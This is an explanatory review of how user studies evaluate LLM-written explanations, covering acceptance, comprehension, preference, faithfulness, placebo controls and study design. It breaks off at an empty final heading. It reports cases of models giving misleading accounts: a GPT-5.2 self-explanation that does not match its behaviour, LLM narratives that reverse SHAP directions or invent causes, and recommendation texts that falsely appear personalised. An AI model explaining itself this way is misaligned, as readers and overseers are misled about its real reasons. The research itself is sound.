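# Evaluating LLM-generated explanations across stakeholder groups: how user studies measure acceptance, comprehension and preference

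## Explanations written by language models and the people who read them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. Its older methods produce numbers and pictures, such as a score for each input or a heat map over a photograph. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write explanations in prose. An LLM can explain a bank's refusal to a loan applicant, justify its own answer to a physics problem, or rewrite a radiologist's report so that a patient can follow it.

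Researchers run user studies to test whether explanations written by language models help the people who read them. Participants read explanations and then rate them, answer questions about them or use them to make decisions. The results are easy to misread, partly because "explanation" can refer to very different kinds of text, and partly because readers can like and believe a text without understanding it.

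### Four kinds of text

Many studies start from a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. In principle, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average change in the prediction when it joins. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes how these scores are turned into prose. Software ranks them by absolute size and puts the top few into a structured prompt with some context, and an LLM writes the text.

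*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) gives an example from a working system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The analysts first got charts with entries such as `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34`. The LLM turned that into "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". This is easier to read but leaves room for error, especially when the LLM goes beyond restating scores and links them into a story of cause and effect. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that LLM narratives can over-interpret the scores, omit some of them or invent causes. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* by Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), the LLM worked from an image of the finished chart, along with notes on the model and the task, which added another step between the numbers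 and the reader.

An LLM can also justify its own answer, which researchers call a self-explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose driving straight on. Its stated reason was that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures.

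A reasoning trace is the text that some models generate before they answer. On a mechanics problem, the trace might start with conservation of energy, then switch to an analysis of forces because there is friction. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point to evidence that a trace need not record how the model reached its answer, though readers often assume it does. Most people who read a commercial model's "reasoning" don't see the raw trace, since, as the paper also notes, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their customers something like a summary instead.

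Finally, LLMs rewrite expert documents for lay readers, in which case there may be no AI decision to explain. A radiologist's "no focal consolidation, mild cardiomegaly" might become "no sign of pneumonia; your heart is slightly enlarged". The rewrite is clearer but changes the meaning slightly, since consolidation has causes other than pneumonia. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists such shifts in meaning as a risk, along with lost nuance and poorly conveyed uncertainty. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a systematic review with a search up to November 2025, found 38 studies, in which 387 lay people and 121 clinicians assessed 12,922 simplified reports.

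### Who reads them, and what they want

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 100 publications and distinguishes five classes of stakeholders: people who operate, build, introduce or regulate AI systems, and people affected by the systems' decisions. The table applies these classes to a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications.

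| Class | At the bank | What they chiefly want |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Loan officers who work with the recommendations | A usable system, and trust that matches its reliability |
| Developers | Engineers who built the model | To verify that it works as intended, and to improve its performance |
| Affected parties | Applicants | Fair and ethical treatment |
| Deployers | Managers who decided to introduce it | Acceptance of the system, and compliance with the law |
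| Regulators | Lawmakers and supervisors | Trustworthy systems, and someone to hold accountable for mistakes |

Most of the publications behind the scheme only assert that explanations serve these wants. When a publication named no stakeholder, Langer and colleagues assigned one, largely by common sense.

Still, the table helps in reading user studies because it shows that acceptance is mainly something deployers want from other people (Langer and colleagues also list regulators). An applicant has no interest in accepting a mistaken refusal. Stakeholders' goals can also conflict. In an experiment on automated personnel selection that Langer and colleagues describe, additional information made the system seem more transparent but lowered acceptance of it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that the formality regulators and auditors need may conflict with the simplicity end users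 want.

These classes group people by role, or what they do with a system. Researchers also group people by expertise, and people with the same role can differ in expertise, just as people with the same expertise can have different roles. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor and a patient who are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model. Both use it to make decisions, the doctor about what to prescribe and the patient about whether to go ahead, but they need different explanations because only the doctor has medical training. Some schemes mix role and expertise. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) lists "domain experts" such as doctors and bankers alongside owners and regulators, although a regulator may well be a domain expert too.

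A single scale from novice to expert does not work much better, because people's expertise is specific to a subject. Suresh and colleagues separate formal knowledge (theory), instrumental knowledge (how to use the tools) and personal knowledge (lived experience), and consider each in three contexts: machine learning, the subject of the data, and the wider social setting. For example, a loan officer may know a great deal about lending and nothing about SHAP, while the applicant knows her own finances better than anyone else involved.

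The labels in a study's abstract can hide participants' backgrounds. Truss and colleagues wanted to study end users and excluded people with doctorates to filter out specialists, yet 59% of their participants reported using XAI tools at least weekly. This matters because the participants with the least previous exposure to XAI gained the most.

### Acceptance, comprehension and preference

Acceptance is willingness to adopt or act on an output and its explanation. Researchers measure it with ratings or by watching what people do. Comprehension needs two separate terms. Perceived understanding is how well readers say they understand, and tested comprehension is how well they do on questions or tasks that require understanding and have a right answer. Preference is which of several explanations a person would choose, rank higher or rate higher.

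An invented case shows how much these can differ. A bank's model estimates Anna's risk of default at 45%, against an average of 20%, and the bank rejects anyone above 30%. Her debts add 16 percentage points, her eight months in her current job add 12, and her clean payment record subtracts 3. An LLM writes: "We declined your application mainly because your debts are high for your income and you started your job recently. Your record of paying on time counted in your favour."

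Anna strongly prefers this text to a bar chart of the same scores. She gives 5 out of 5 to "I understand why the bank refused me". A researcher then asks whether the bank would have approved her after three years in the same job, with everything else unchanged. Anna says yes, but when the researcher reruns the model with that one change, the risk comes out at 33% and she would still be refused. The text contained nothing false, but it left out the cut-off and the size of each contribution. Anna accepts the refusal and decides to reapply in a couple of years because she misunderstood the explanation.

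Ben, another applicant with the same scores, works through the bar chart and gets the question right. He then files a complaint because he thinks it is unfair to mark people down for having just finished their training. His comprehension is high and his acceptance is low, but it would be odd to call that a failure of the explanation.

XAIstories is an LLM system that turns SHAP scores, among other things, into short narratives. In the first experiments, as summarized in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), general users found the SHAP narratives more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases. Their objective understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly, but their agreement with the AI's decisions did not change. Satisfaction is an even weaker guide to whether an explanation is useful. *Not All Explanations are Created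 Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that satisfaction can rise with a placebo explanation, which has the form of an explanation but gives no useful information. Yet *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists six systems that turn SHAP scores into prose, including XAIstories, and finds that their developers evaluated them only on ratings, comprehension surveys or automated grading.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

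Acceptance, comprehension and preference describe a reader, whereas faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that human judgement of an explanation can only measure plausibility, because people who could compare the explanation with the model's real reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. If Anna's letter had cited her new job when the model had relied on her postcode, she would have had no way to notice and no reason to rate the letter lower.

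Neither high ratings nor better decisions by users can establish that an explanation reflects how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the maps with real words more convincing, trust the model on those occasions and make better decisions, even though the highlighting doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

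Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a lay person may find an explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. An average plausibility score over a mixed group is therefore not very informative.

To get at faithfulness, researchers test explanations against the model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They had five LLMs predict the answers of 18 models on 7,000 slightly altered cases, with and without the explanation, and computed:

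normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure, so their self-explanations did carry information about how they decide. But roughly 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 explained one answer with the principle of not taking active measures, which would have seemed respectable to a reader who saw only that answer. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

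This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information, though the predictors were LLMs, and people might extract less from the same text. Other tests can give different results. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measured how often models could edit an input so that their own prediction changed, and found that this rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models. Every test is a proxy with its own assumptions because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual tests suit LLMs, because removing a comma can change an output.

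Rewritten expert documents are easier to check. The relevant standard is agreement with the source or with external facts, which Herrera (2025) calls truthfulness in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*. A radiologist can judge this by reading the original report and the rewrite side by side.

### Designs, scales and effect sizes

In a within-participant design, each person sees every condition. Truss and colleagues had 128 people rate seven charts twice, once with LLM text and once without, and randomised which came first. Each person's ratings are compared with their own, so people who rate everything generously don't skew the result. But because participants see both versions, they carry impressions from the first round into the second and may guess what the researchers hope to find.

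In a between-participant design, each person sees only one condition. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, including a raw reasoning trace and an answer with no explanation. This design prevents one condition from affecting responses to another, but differences between individuals add noise to the comparison, and detecting the same effect usually takes many more people than in a within-participant design.

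Most ratings come from Likert items, which are statements that participants rate on an ordered scale, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Truss and colleagues measured perceived understanding with a single five-point item, "I understand how the model works". Researchers commonly average such ratings, which treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

The average on that item rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the LLM text. A standardised effect size expresses such a difference in units of spread, so readers can compare results from different scales. A common choice for within-participant designs is d_z, the mean of the individual changes divided by their standard deviation. Here d_z was 0.47, which means that about two in three participants gave higher ratings with the text, if the changes follow a bell curve. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2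 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* warns against applying conversions from between-participant designs to within-participant ones.

The effect size for the gain that Truss and colleagues found drops from 0.47 to 0.33 if the gain is divided by the spread of the single ratings, about 1.05 points. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, considers d_z-type measures the best summary when the question is about change within a person. These measures are a poor basis for comparison with a study in which each person saw only one condition.

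## What participants are shown and what it is compared with

An effect size measures how people responded to particular texts compared with particular alternatives. Researchers choose the texts and the alternatives before recruiting participants. They pick the AI outputs to explain, write a prompt, choose a language model, and decide how many texts to generate and which to keep. Some also check the texts for errors. All of these choices can change the result.

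### From source output to finished text

Researchers must first choose which cases to explain, and a study that uses only correct predictions would miss how explanations change when the model is wrong. In *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025) studied a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and deliberately included reviews it had labelled wrongly. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA the scores for each word from SHAP and a similar method, LIME, then inspected the explanations by hand. The explanations were generally good when the label was right. When it was wrong, the LLMs sometimes added comments of their own, and Claude sometimes argued for the opposite label.

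*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* studies LLM explanations for people whom a model marked as bad risks, such as loan applicants. Its prompt gave the LLM the three largest SHAP scores, the applicant's details and the averages for accepted applicants. The averages let the LLM write that a 48-month loan was much longer than the 18 months typical of approved applicants. But the extra material also caused errors, as one model sometimes replaced an employee's details with the most common value among accepted employees.

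Researchers can also compare explanations generated from different prompts. In *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024) had an LLM explain outcomes in business processes, varying whether the prompt contained a description of the process, feature scores, a map of which steps cause which, or some combination. Based on 49 completed questionnaires, they concluded that the added input made explanations seem more faithful but harder to understand.

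An LLM's word choice is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* used temperature 0, at which a model produces nearly the same text each time. *Quality Without Usefulness* used temperature 1.0 and generated one text per case from each of two models, so a second run would have produced different wording.

### Errors that sound right

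*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* gives the best evidence on how often LLM prose distorts its source. Five LLMs each explained 400 unfavourable decisions, and the researchers checked whether each text had the right values, order of importance and direction of influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right for 98.6% of the scores and GPT-4o mini for 71.2%. Each text covered three scores, so if errors were independent, about 4% of Claude's texts and 64% of GPT-4o mini's would get at least one direction wrong.

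In 86% of these reversals, the LLM cited a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases because it associated longer experience with commitment. Some students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past". The paper calls such statements plausible falsehoods. A participant who believes one may fail a comprehension question even after reading the explanation carefully, and a researcher who has not checked the text will conclude that she did not understand it.

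Checking thousands of texts by hand is slow, so the researchers had another LLM extract each stated value, direction and rank without seeing the correct answers. Software then compared these with the original scores. In a hand-checked sample of 100 texts, the extraction was fully correct for 94. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that also sends mismatches back for correction. Neither check would catch an invented cause linking two correctly reported scores.

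Prompting alone is less dependable. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu instructed the LLMs in the prompt not to justify the scores or comment on the review, but this only partly worked. Fahland and colleagues reviewed every text for correctness before participants saw it. This keeps errors from affecting the ratings, but the results then apply only to texts that an expert has approved, so a bank that sends out unreviewed letters can't count on the same response.

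### The best draft and the only draft

Choosing which explanations to show participants can inflate ratings considerably. Suppose a researcher generates five drafts per case, and the average ratings readers would give them have a standard deviation of half a point. If the researcher always picks the draft readers would rate highest, the chosen texts will score about 0.58 points above the average draft, because the best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. This difference is larger than the 0.35-point gain in perceived understanding that Truss and colleagues found.

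Selecting which explanations participants see is less of a problem when the result is negative. *Quality Without Usefulness* used a combination of methods and LLMs that had scored well on text quality in an earlier study, and found no gain in accuracy on any of five tasks. These texts should have been more likely to help than average ones, so the selection makes the negative result more convincing.

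Using one text per scenario causes a different difficulty. When the same people read the same few texts, the uncertainty in the average rating has two main parts:

variance of the average ≈ (variance between people ÷ number of people) + (variance between texts ÷ number of texts)

Recruiting more people reduces only the error that comes from differences between participants. If a study uses four texts whose scores have a standard deviation of half a point, differences between the texts still leave a standard error of 0.25 points, even with thousands of readers. Palod and colleagues gave everyone the same four problems, which stops an easy problem from favouring one type of explanation, but four problems are a small basis for claims about explanations in general.

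The same caution applies to the choice of LLM. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, the two most expensive models were the most faithful, so an experiment with GPT-4o mini is poor evidence about stronger models.

### Choosing a comparison

Suppose researchers want to test the letter that the bank's LLM wrote to Anna, the rejected loan applicant. They could compare it with any of the following.

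| Comparison | What Anna would get | What researchers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | "We declined your application." | Whether adding the letter changes anything |
| The source | A bar chart of her three scores | Whether prose adds something to the scores |
| Template | "Debts: +16 points. Time in job: +12. Payment record: −3." | Whether the LLM's wording matters when the facts are the same |
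| Placebo | "Our model weighed your details and found the risk too high." | Whether the content matters, or only the presence of an explanation |
| Expert-written text | A letter from a loan officer who has the same scores | Whether the LLM writes as well as a skilled person |
| Another LLM text | A letter from a different model or prompt | Which model or prompt works better |

Comparing an explanation with no explanation is the easiest design to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. A placebo explanation might have had the same effect.

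An LLM text based on SHAP scores passes on some of those scores, so a reader who gets the text has more information than a reader who gets nothing. Any difference between the two could therefore come from the scores rather than the prose. To avoid this ambiguity, *Quality Without Usefulness* provided the scores and the model's performance figures in both conditions and varied only the prose.

Templates are sentences with gaps that software fills in, so they rarely misstate the source, but they can be clumsy. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compares templates with LLM answers in 20 exchanges between users and a system that explains loan and diabetes predictions. An LLM wrote one alternative to each template answer, and 9 experts and 11 lay people rated the two side by side. On a five-point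 scale for usefulness, experts gave the LLM answers 4.19 and the templates 2.94. Lay people gave them 3.94 and 2.49.

Experts, though, rated the templates higher for factual correctness, at 4.54 against 3.82 for the LLM answers. The gap was widest for answers based on SHAP, where the templates scored 4.55 and the LLM answers 2.35, because the LLM sometimes misread which direction on the chart was favourable. Lay people saw no significant difference in correctness, and preferred the LLM answers even when these contained errors. The experts hardly agreed with one another about correctness overall, so the exact averages deserve little weight. Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that some templates were technical and less polished, which may explain part of the LLM's advantage.

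An expert-written text is a tougher comparison. It is fair only if the expert has the same facts and a similar word limit, and participants don't know who wrote each text. Comparing one LLM text with another helps researchers choose a model or prompt, but the winner may still be no better than a template or a placebo.

### Placebo explanations and the chess experiment

Shymanski and colleagues tested their claim about placebos and satisfaction using chess puzzles on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The puzzles involved forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Participants had up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles.

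During practice, an AI assistant recommended a move whenever a participant made a mistake. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the recommendation already implied. The third group got the recommendation with an "actionable" explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". No group got explanations during the test. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests the effect of an explanation's content and provides no direct evidence about explanations written by LLMs.

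Of the 108 people who attempted practice puzzles, 97 went on to the test. The researchers then discarded attempts that were incomplete, took more than five minutes or included more than ten mistakes, which left 70 people in the test data. They scored each puzzle as:

score = 1 ÷ √(moves × seconds)

Someone who needed two moves and 30 seconds would score 0.129, and someone who needed two moves and 48 seconds would score 0.102.

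| Group | People in test data | Practice score | Test score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7.3% |
| Placebo | 25 | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21.3% |
| Actionable | 25 | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2.2% |

On the test, which participants took without the assistant, the actionable group beat the placebo group (p = 0.024, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2.4% of the time). The actionable group's lead over the group without explanations was not statistically significant. The placebo group had done better than the group without explanations during practice, but it had the lowest average on the test.

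The 96 people who completed the final survey rated their satisfaction with the practice section and the assistant, and how much the explanations had helped. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups, so the survey alone would not have shown that one set of explanations taught people more than another.

The experiment did not confirm the researchers' prediction that a placebo would satisfy people more than no explanation. With about 30 people per group, the lack of a significant difference does not show that all three groups were equally satisfied. Another concern is that filtering removed 163 of 371 test attempts, including unfinished ones, which may have come disproportionately from people who had learned little. The explanations also briefly blurred the rest of the screen, and the researchers suspect that this annoyed people and hid some of the benefit.

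Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction*, with 63 people each in the actionable, placebo and no-explanation groups. Participants chose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming US Social Security benefits. The placebo group might read that claiming at 70 pays this person the most, whereas the actionable group read that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. In the test, answers were off by an average of 2.52 years in the actionable group, 3.05 in the placebo group and 2.87 in the no-explanation group. The actionable group again did clearly better than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but its advantage over the no-explanation group was not quite significant on this measure (p = 0.073).

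This time the researchers also tested for equivalence, defined as a difference in satisfaction of less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The result was narrowly significant for satisfaction with the assistant (p = 0.048) but not significant for satisfaction with the practice section. This is better evidence than the chess survey that people can be about as satisfied with an assistant that teaches them nothing as with one that teaches them something. The researchers again wrote the explanations themselves.

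A more demanding placebo for LLM texts is a fluent explanation that an LLM wrote for a different case, so that it matches the real one in style and approximate length. *Quality Without Usefulness* tested this with LLMs as the readers, which had to judge how far off an energy forecast was. Their accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the mismatched one, and none of these differences was significant. Their average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5, respectively. Human readers may respond differently.

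A mismatched text may not be a placebo. *Beyond Satisfaction* excludes random and false explanations because they can mislead people, and an explanation of someone else's case contains false statements about this one. If it did worse than the real text, that could be because it misled readers or because the real text helped them. An empty but true statement avoids this problem, though it is usually shorter and duller than the explanation it replaces. Researchers should use both where possible.

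### Convincing reasons for a bestseller list

In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026) compared template explanations with LLM-written ones for music and film recommendations. Two of their three recommenders used the user's history. The third recommended the most popular items to everyone, so the only true explanation was that many people liked them. For 50 users in each domain, they took each recommender's top five items and explained each item five times, once with a template and once with each of four LLM prompts. One prompt contained just the item and the recommendation method. The other three added the user's profile and tastes, and one of these asked the LLM to write as a critic.

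GPT-4.1 mini, which had also written the main set of texts, scored the explanations from 1 to 5. For the popular items, templates averaged 1.93 for music and 2.34 for films. LLM texts that used the user's profile averaged between 4.03 and 4.18, not far below the texts for personalised recommendations. These profile-based texts linked a popular item to the user's known tastes, which made the recommendation appear personal when it wasn't.

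The music templates for popular items scored 1.01 on transparency, almost the lowest possible score, even though they gave the real reason for the recommendation. Transparency meant how well a text conveys the reasoning behind a recommendation. The judge received the user's profile, the item and the explanation, but no separate account of how the recommender worked. Its accuracy score measured whether a text fitted the user's known preferences, so a text could score well while giving the wrong reason for the recommendation.

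These scores don't measure how many people would be fooled, but a person using a music app has no more access to the recommender's workings than the judge did. The high scores would have seemed encouraging without the template as a comparison and a recommender known to ignore personal taste.

### Length, tone, format and order

LLM explanations are often longer than the texts researchers compare them with, and length alone affects readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the LLM's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Uncertain wording lowered confidence. If an LLM explanation is longer and sounds more certain than a template explanation, higher trust in it may have little to do with its content.

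Word limits reduce this problem, but they can change the content. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* set a limit of 250 words. In letters for rejected law school applicants, Claude sometimes used part of that limit to say that race and gender had played no role. Letters with this statement mentioned 10.7% of the applicant's less important details, compared with 23.6% for letters without it.

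Researchers can also change the tone by changing only the instructions. In Oshchepkov and Tommasel's study, asking for a critic's voice raised persuasiveness by about 0.3 points and slightly lowered transparency, compared with a plain prompt that had the same information.

Format is harder to hold constant because a chart and a paragraph differ in many ways at once. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared pictures, rules and prose, each against its own baseline without explanations. Total trust scores rose with all three formats, from 59.3 to 60.9 for prose. A researcher who had tested only prose might have attributed the increase to the language, even though scores also rose with pictures and rules.

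In within-participant designs, order also matters, since people may give higher ratings once they are used to the task. Counterbalancing corrects for this by showing half the participants the LLM text first and the other half the comparison condition first. Suppose the LLM text adds *g* points and whatever comes second gets *b* extra points. The measured gain is *g* + *b* for people who see the LLM text second and *g* − *b* for people who see it first, which averages to *g*.

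Counterbalancing the order of the two conditions works only if the order effect is the same in both directions. Someone who reads the LLM's account of a chart may remember it when the chart is later shown alone. If that raises the later rating by *c*, the average measured gain is *g* − *c*/2, which is lower than the true gain *g*. Using different charts in the two conditions avoids much of this problem if researchers also swap which charts get the text.

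Rotation applies the same idea to the source of the texts. *LLM4Trust* (2026) rotated explanations from three LLMs across three versions of a questionnaire, so that each of 12 questions came with a different LLM's explanation in each version. No LLM could then gain an advantage from being paired with the easy questions. But only 20 volunteers took part, so if they were split evenly across the versions, six or seven people read each explanation.

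### What GUIDE-LLM asks authors to report

Readers can judge these choices only if authors report them. *A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) presents GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for studies that use LLMs in behavioural and social science. The checklist's expert panel had 80 members from fields such as psychology, economics and machine learning.

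GUIDE-LLM has 14 core items. Several apply directly to the making of explanations:

- the exact model version and the date of access, instead of a label like "ChatGPT"
- settings such as temperature, and the number of runs
- the full prompt and any system-wide instructions, with an account of how the authors refined the prompt and whether they did so after seeing results
- whether people checked the texts before participants saw them, who the reviewers were, and whether they checked all the texts or a sample
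- how the authors cleaned up the output, and how they chose between texts when they had generated several

The remaining items include what the LLM was for, whether it had web search or memory of earlier conversations, how the authors handled personal data, whether they shared their code, and any ties to AI companies.

Reporting even the first item on this list, the model that wrote the explanations, would help. Feustel and colleagues name GPT-4.1 in one passage and GPT-4o in another. Reporting how the texts were chosen would show whether participants read typical drafts or the best of many.

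The checklist has an optional item on how authors who compare models or methods kept the comparison fair. It has no item on the order in which participants read the texts or on whether the texts were equally long. Authors could therefore complete the whole checklist for a study that compared a polished 200-word letter with a one-line template.

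## Measuring acceptance

Studies measure stated acceptance through ratings of trust, satisfaction and intention to use, and behavioural acceptance by observing what people do with an AI's output, such as agreeing with an answer, switching to it or following a recommendation. Ratings are easier to collect because they don't require a decision task or a list of correct answers.

### Ratings and actions

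*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* includes a survey of 12 cardiologists who read reports that an LLM had written from SHAP scores to explain heartbeat classifications. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the model's predictions, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper presents these responses as a sign of practical utility. But the cardiologists only rated reports in this survey, so it does not show whether the explanations would have changed or improved a diagnosis.

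Ratings can be a poor guide to how much people look at an explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians who received safe and unsafe AI recommendations with explanations. The physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look noticeably more at the explanations for unsafe ones. The usefulness they reported did not correlate with how much attention they gave the explanations.

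People may also follow an AI that they rate badly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For 37 students, GPT-4.5 argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer, whether right or wrong.

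In a survey at the end, these 37 students rated their likelihood of following the assistant's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. They also recognised that it had often been wrong. Yet in the fifth conversation it had persuaded 61% of them to accept its answer. A researcher with only the survey would have concluded that the students had learned to ignore the assistant.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

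The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It is easy to collect but counts people who would have given the same answer on their own. Switching avoids this problem. Researchers collect an initial answer, show the AI's answer and its explanation, and then count how many of the people who disagreed switch to the AI's answer.

Some people would switch anyway because they had been guessing. Jones and colleagues therefore compared switching with a chance baseline:

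chance of switching = (1 − initial confidence) ÷ 2

How often someone would switch by chance depends on their confidence, from never if they are certain to half the time if they have no idea. The fifth conversation used questions chosen because the students felt unsure about them. Their average confidence was 21%, so about 40% would be expected to switch by chance. The 61% who followed the consistently wrong assistant look less gullible against that baseline, though the difference was still statistically significant. When the assistant had been right in the first four conversations, 95% switched.

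For numerical decisions, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood for an operation. An AI system recommends 6, and she orders 5. Her weight of advice is (5 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way to the recommendation. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The score is undefined when the advice matches the initial decision and unstable when the two are close. If she had planned to order 5 units and ordered 7 after the AI recommended 6, her score would have been 2. Researchers usually exclude such cases or cap the scores.

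*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) used before-and-after decisions with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They saw the system's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with the chart and a clinical explanation. Each version came with six short patient cases, in a counterbalanced order. The study concerns clinical prose in general rather than language models, but its comparison is relevant to anyone who wants an LLM to put SHAP scores into words.

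Acceptance was highest when the clinical explanation was added. Among residents (doctors still in specialist training), the average weight of advice was 0.51 with the result alone, 0.59 with the chart and 0.73 with the chart and clinical explanation. Among senior faculty, it was 0.34, 0.57 and 0.73. Since the explanation always came with the chart, the study can't show how the explanation would have affected acceptance by itself.

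Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings correlated with acceptance in this study, so they have some value, but they can exaggerate how much an explanation increases acceptance. In surgical departments, average trust was about 1.5 standard deviations higher with the full explanation than with the plain result. The weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, about 0.3 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly across the three versions.

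A high weight of advice isn't necessarily good. If the patient in the invented case needed only 2 units, the surgeon's score of 0.75 reflects overreliance. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work that criticises the measure because it doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. The increases among residents and faculty are improvements only if the system's recommendations were better than the clinicians' first decisions.

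### Why right and wrong advice need separate scores

To find out whether an explanation helps people judge advice, researchers need both cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. They can then calculate *R*, the share of right answers that people accept, and *W*, the share of wrong answers they accept.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A simple measure of it is *R* − *W*, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. Bias is the general tendency to accept or reject answers, regardless of whether they are right. Suppose that people who see only an AI's answers accept 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation might raise these rates to 80% and 60%, which changes bias but leaves discrimination at 20 points. An informative explanation might instead change the original rates to 70% and 30%,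 which doubles discrimination without changing bias.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the share of answers that people judge correctly is:

accuracy = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *W*)

When the AI is right half the time, the persuasive explanation leaves people's accuracy at 60%, while the informative one raises it to 70%. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the persuasive explanation raises accuracy to 76%, while the informative one again raises it only to 70%. So when the AI is reliable, an explanation that just makes people more compliant can look better than one that helps them think.

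### Five ways to present an exam answer

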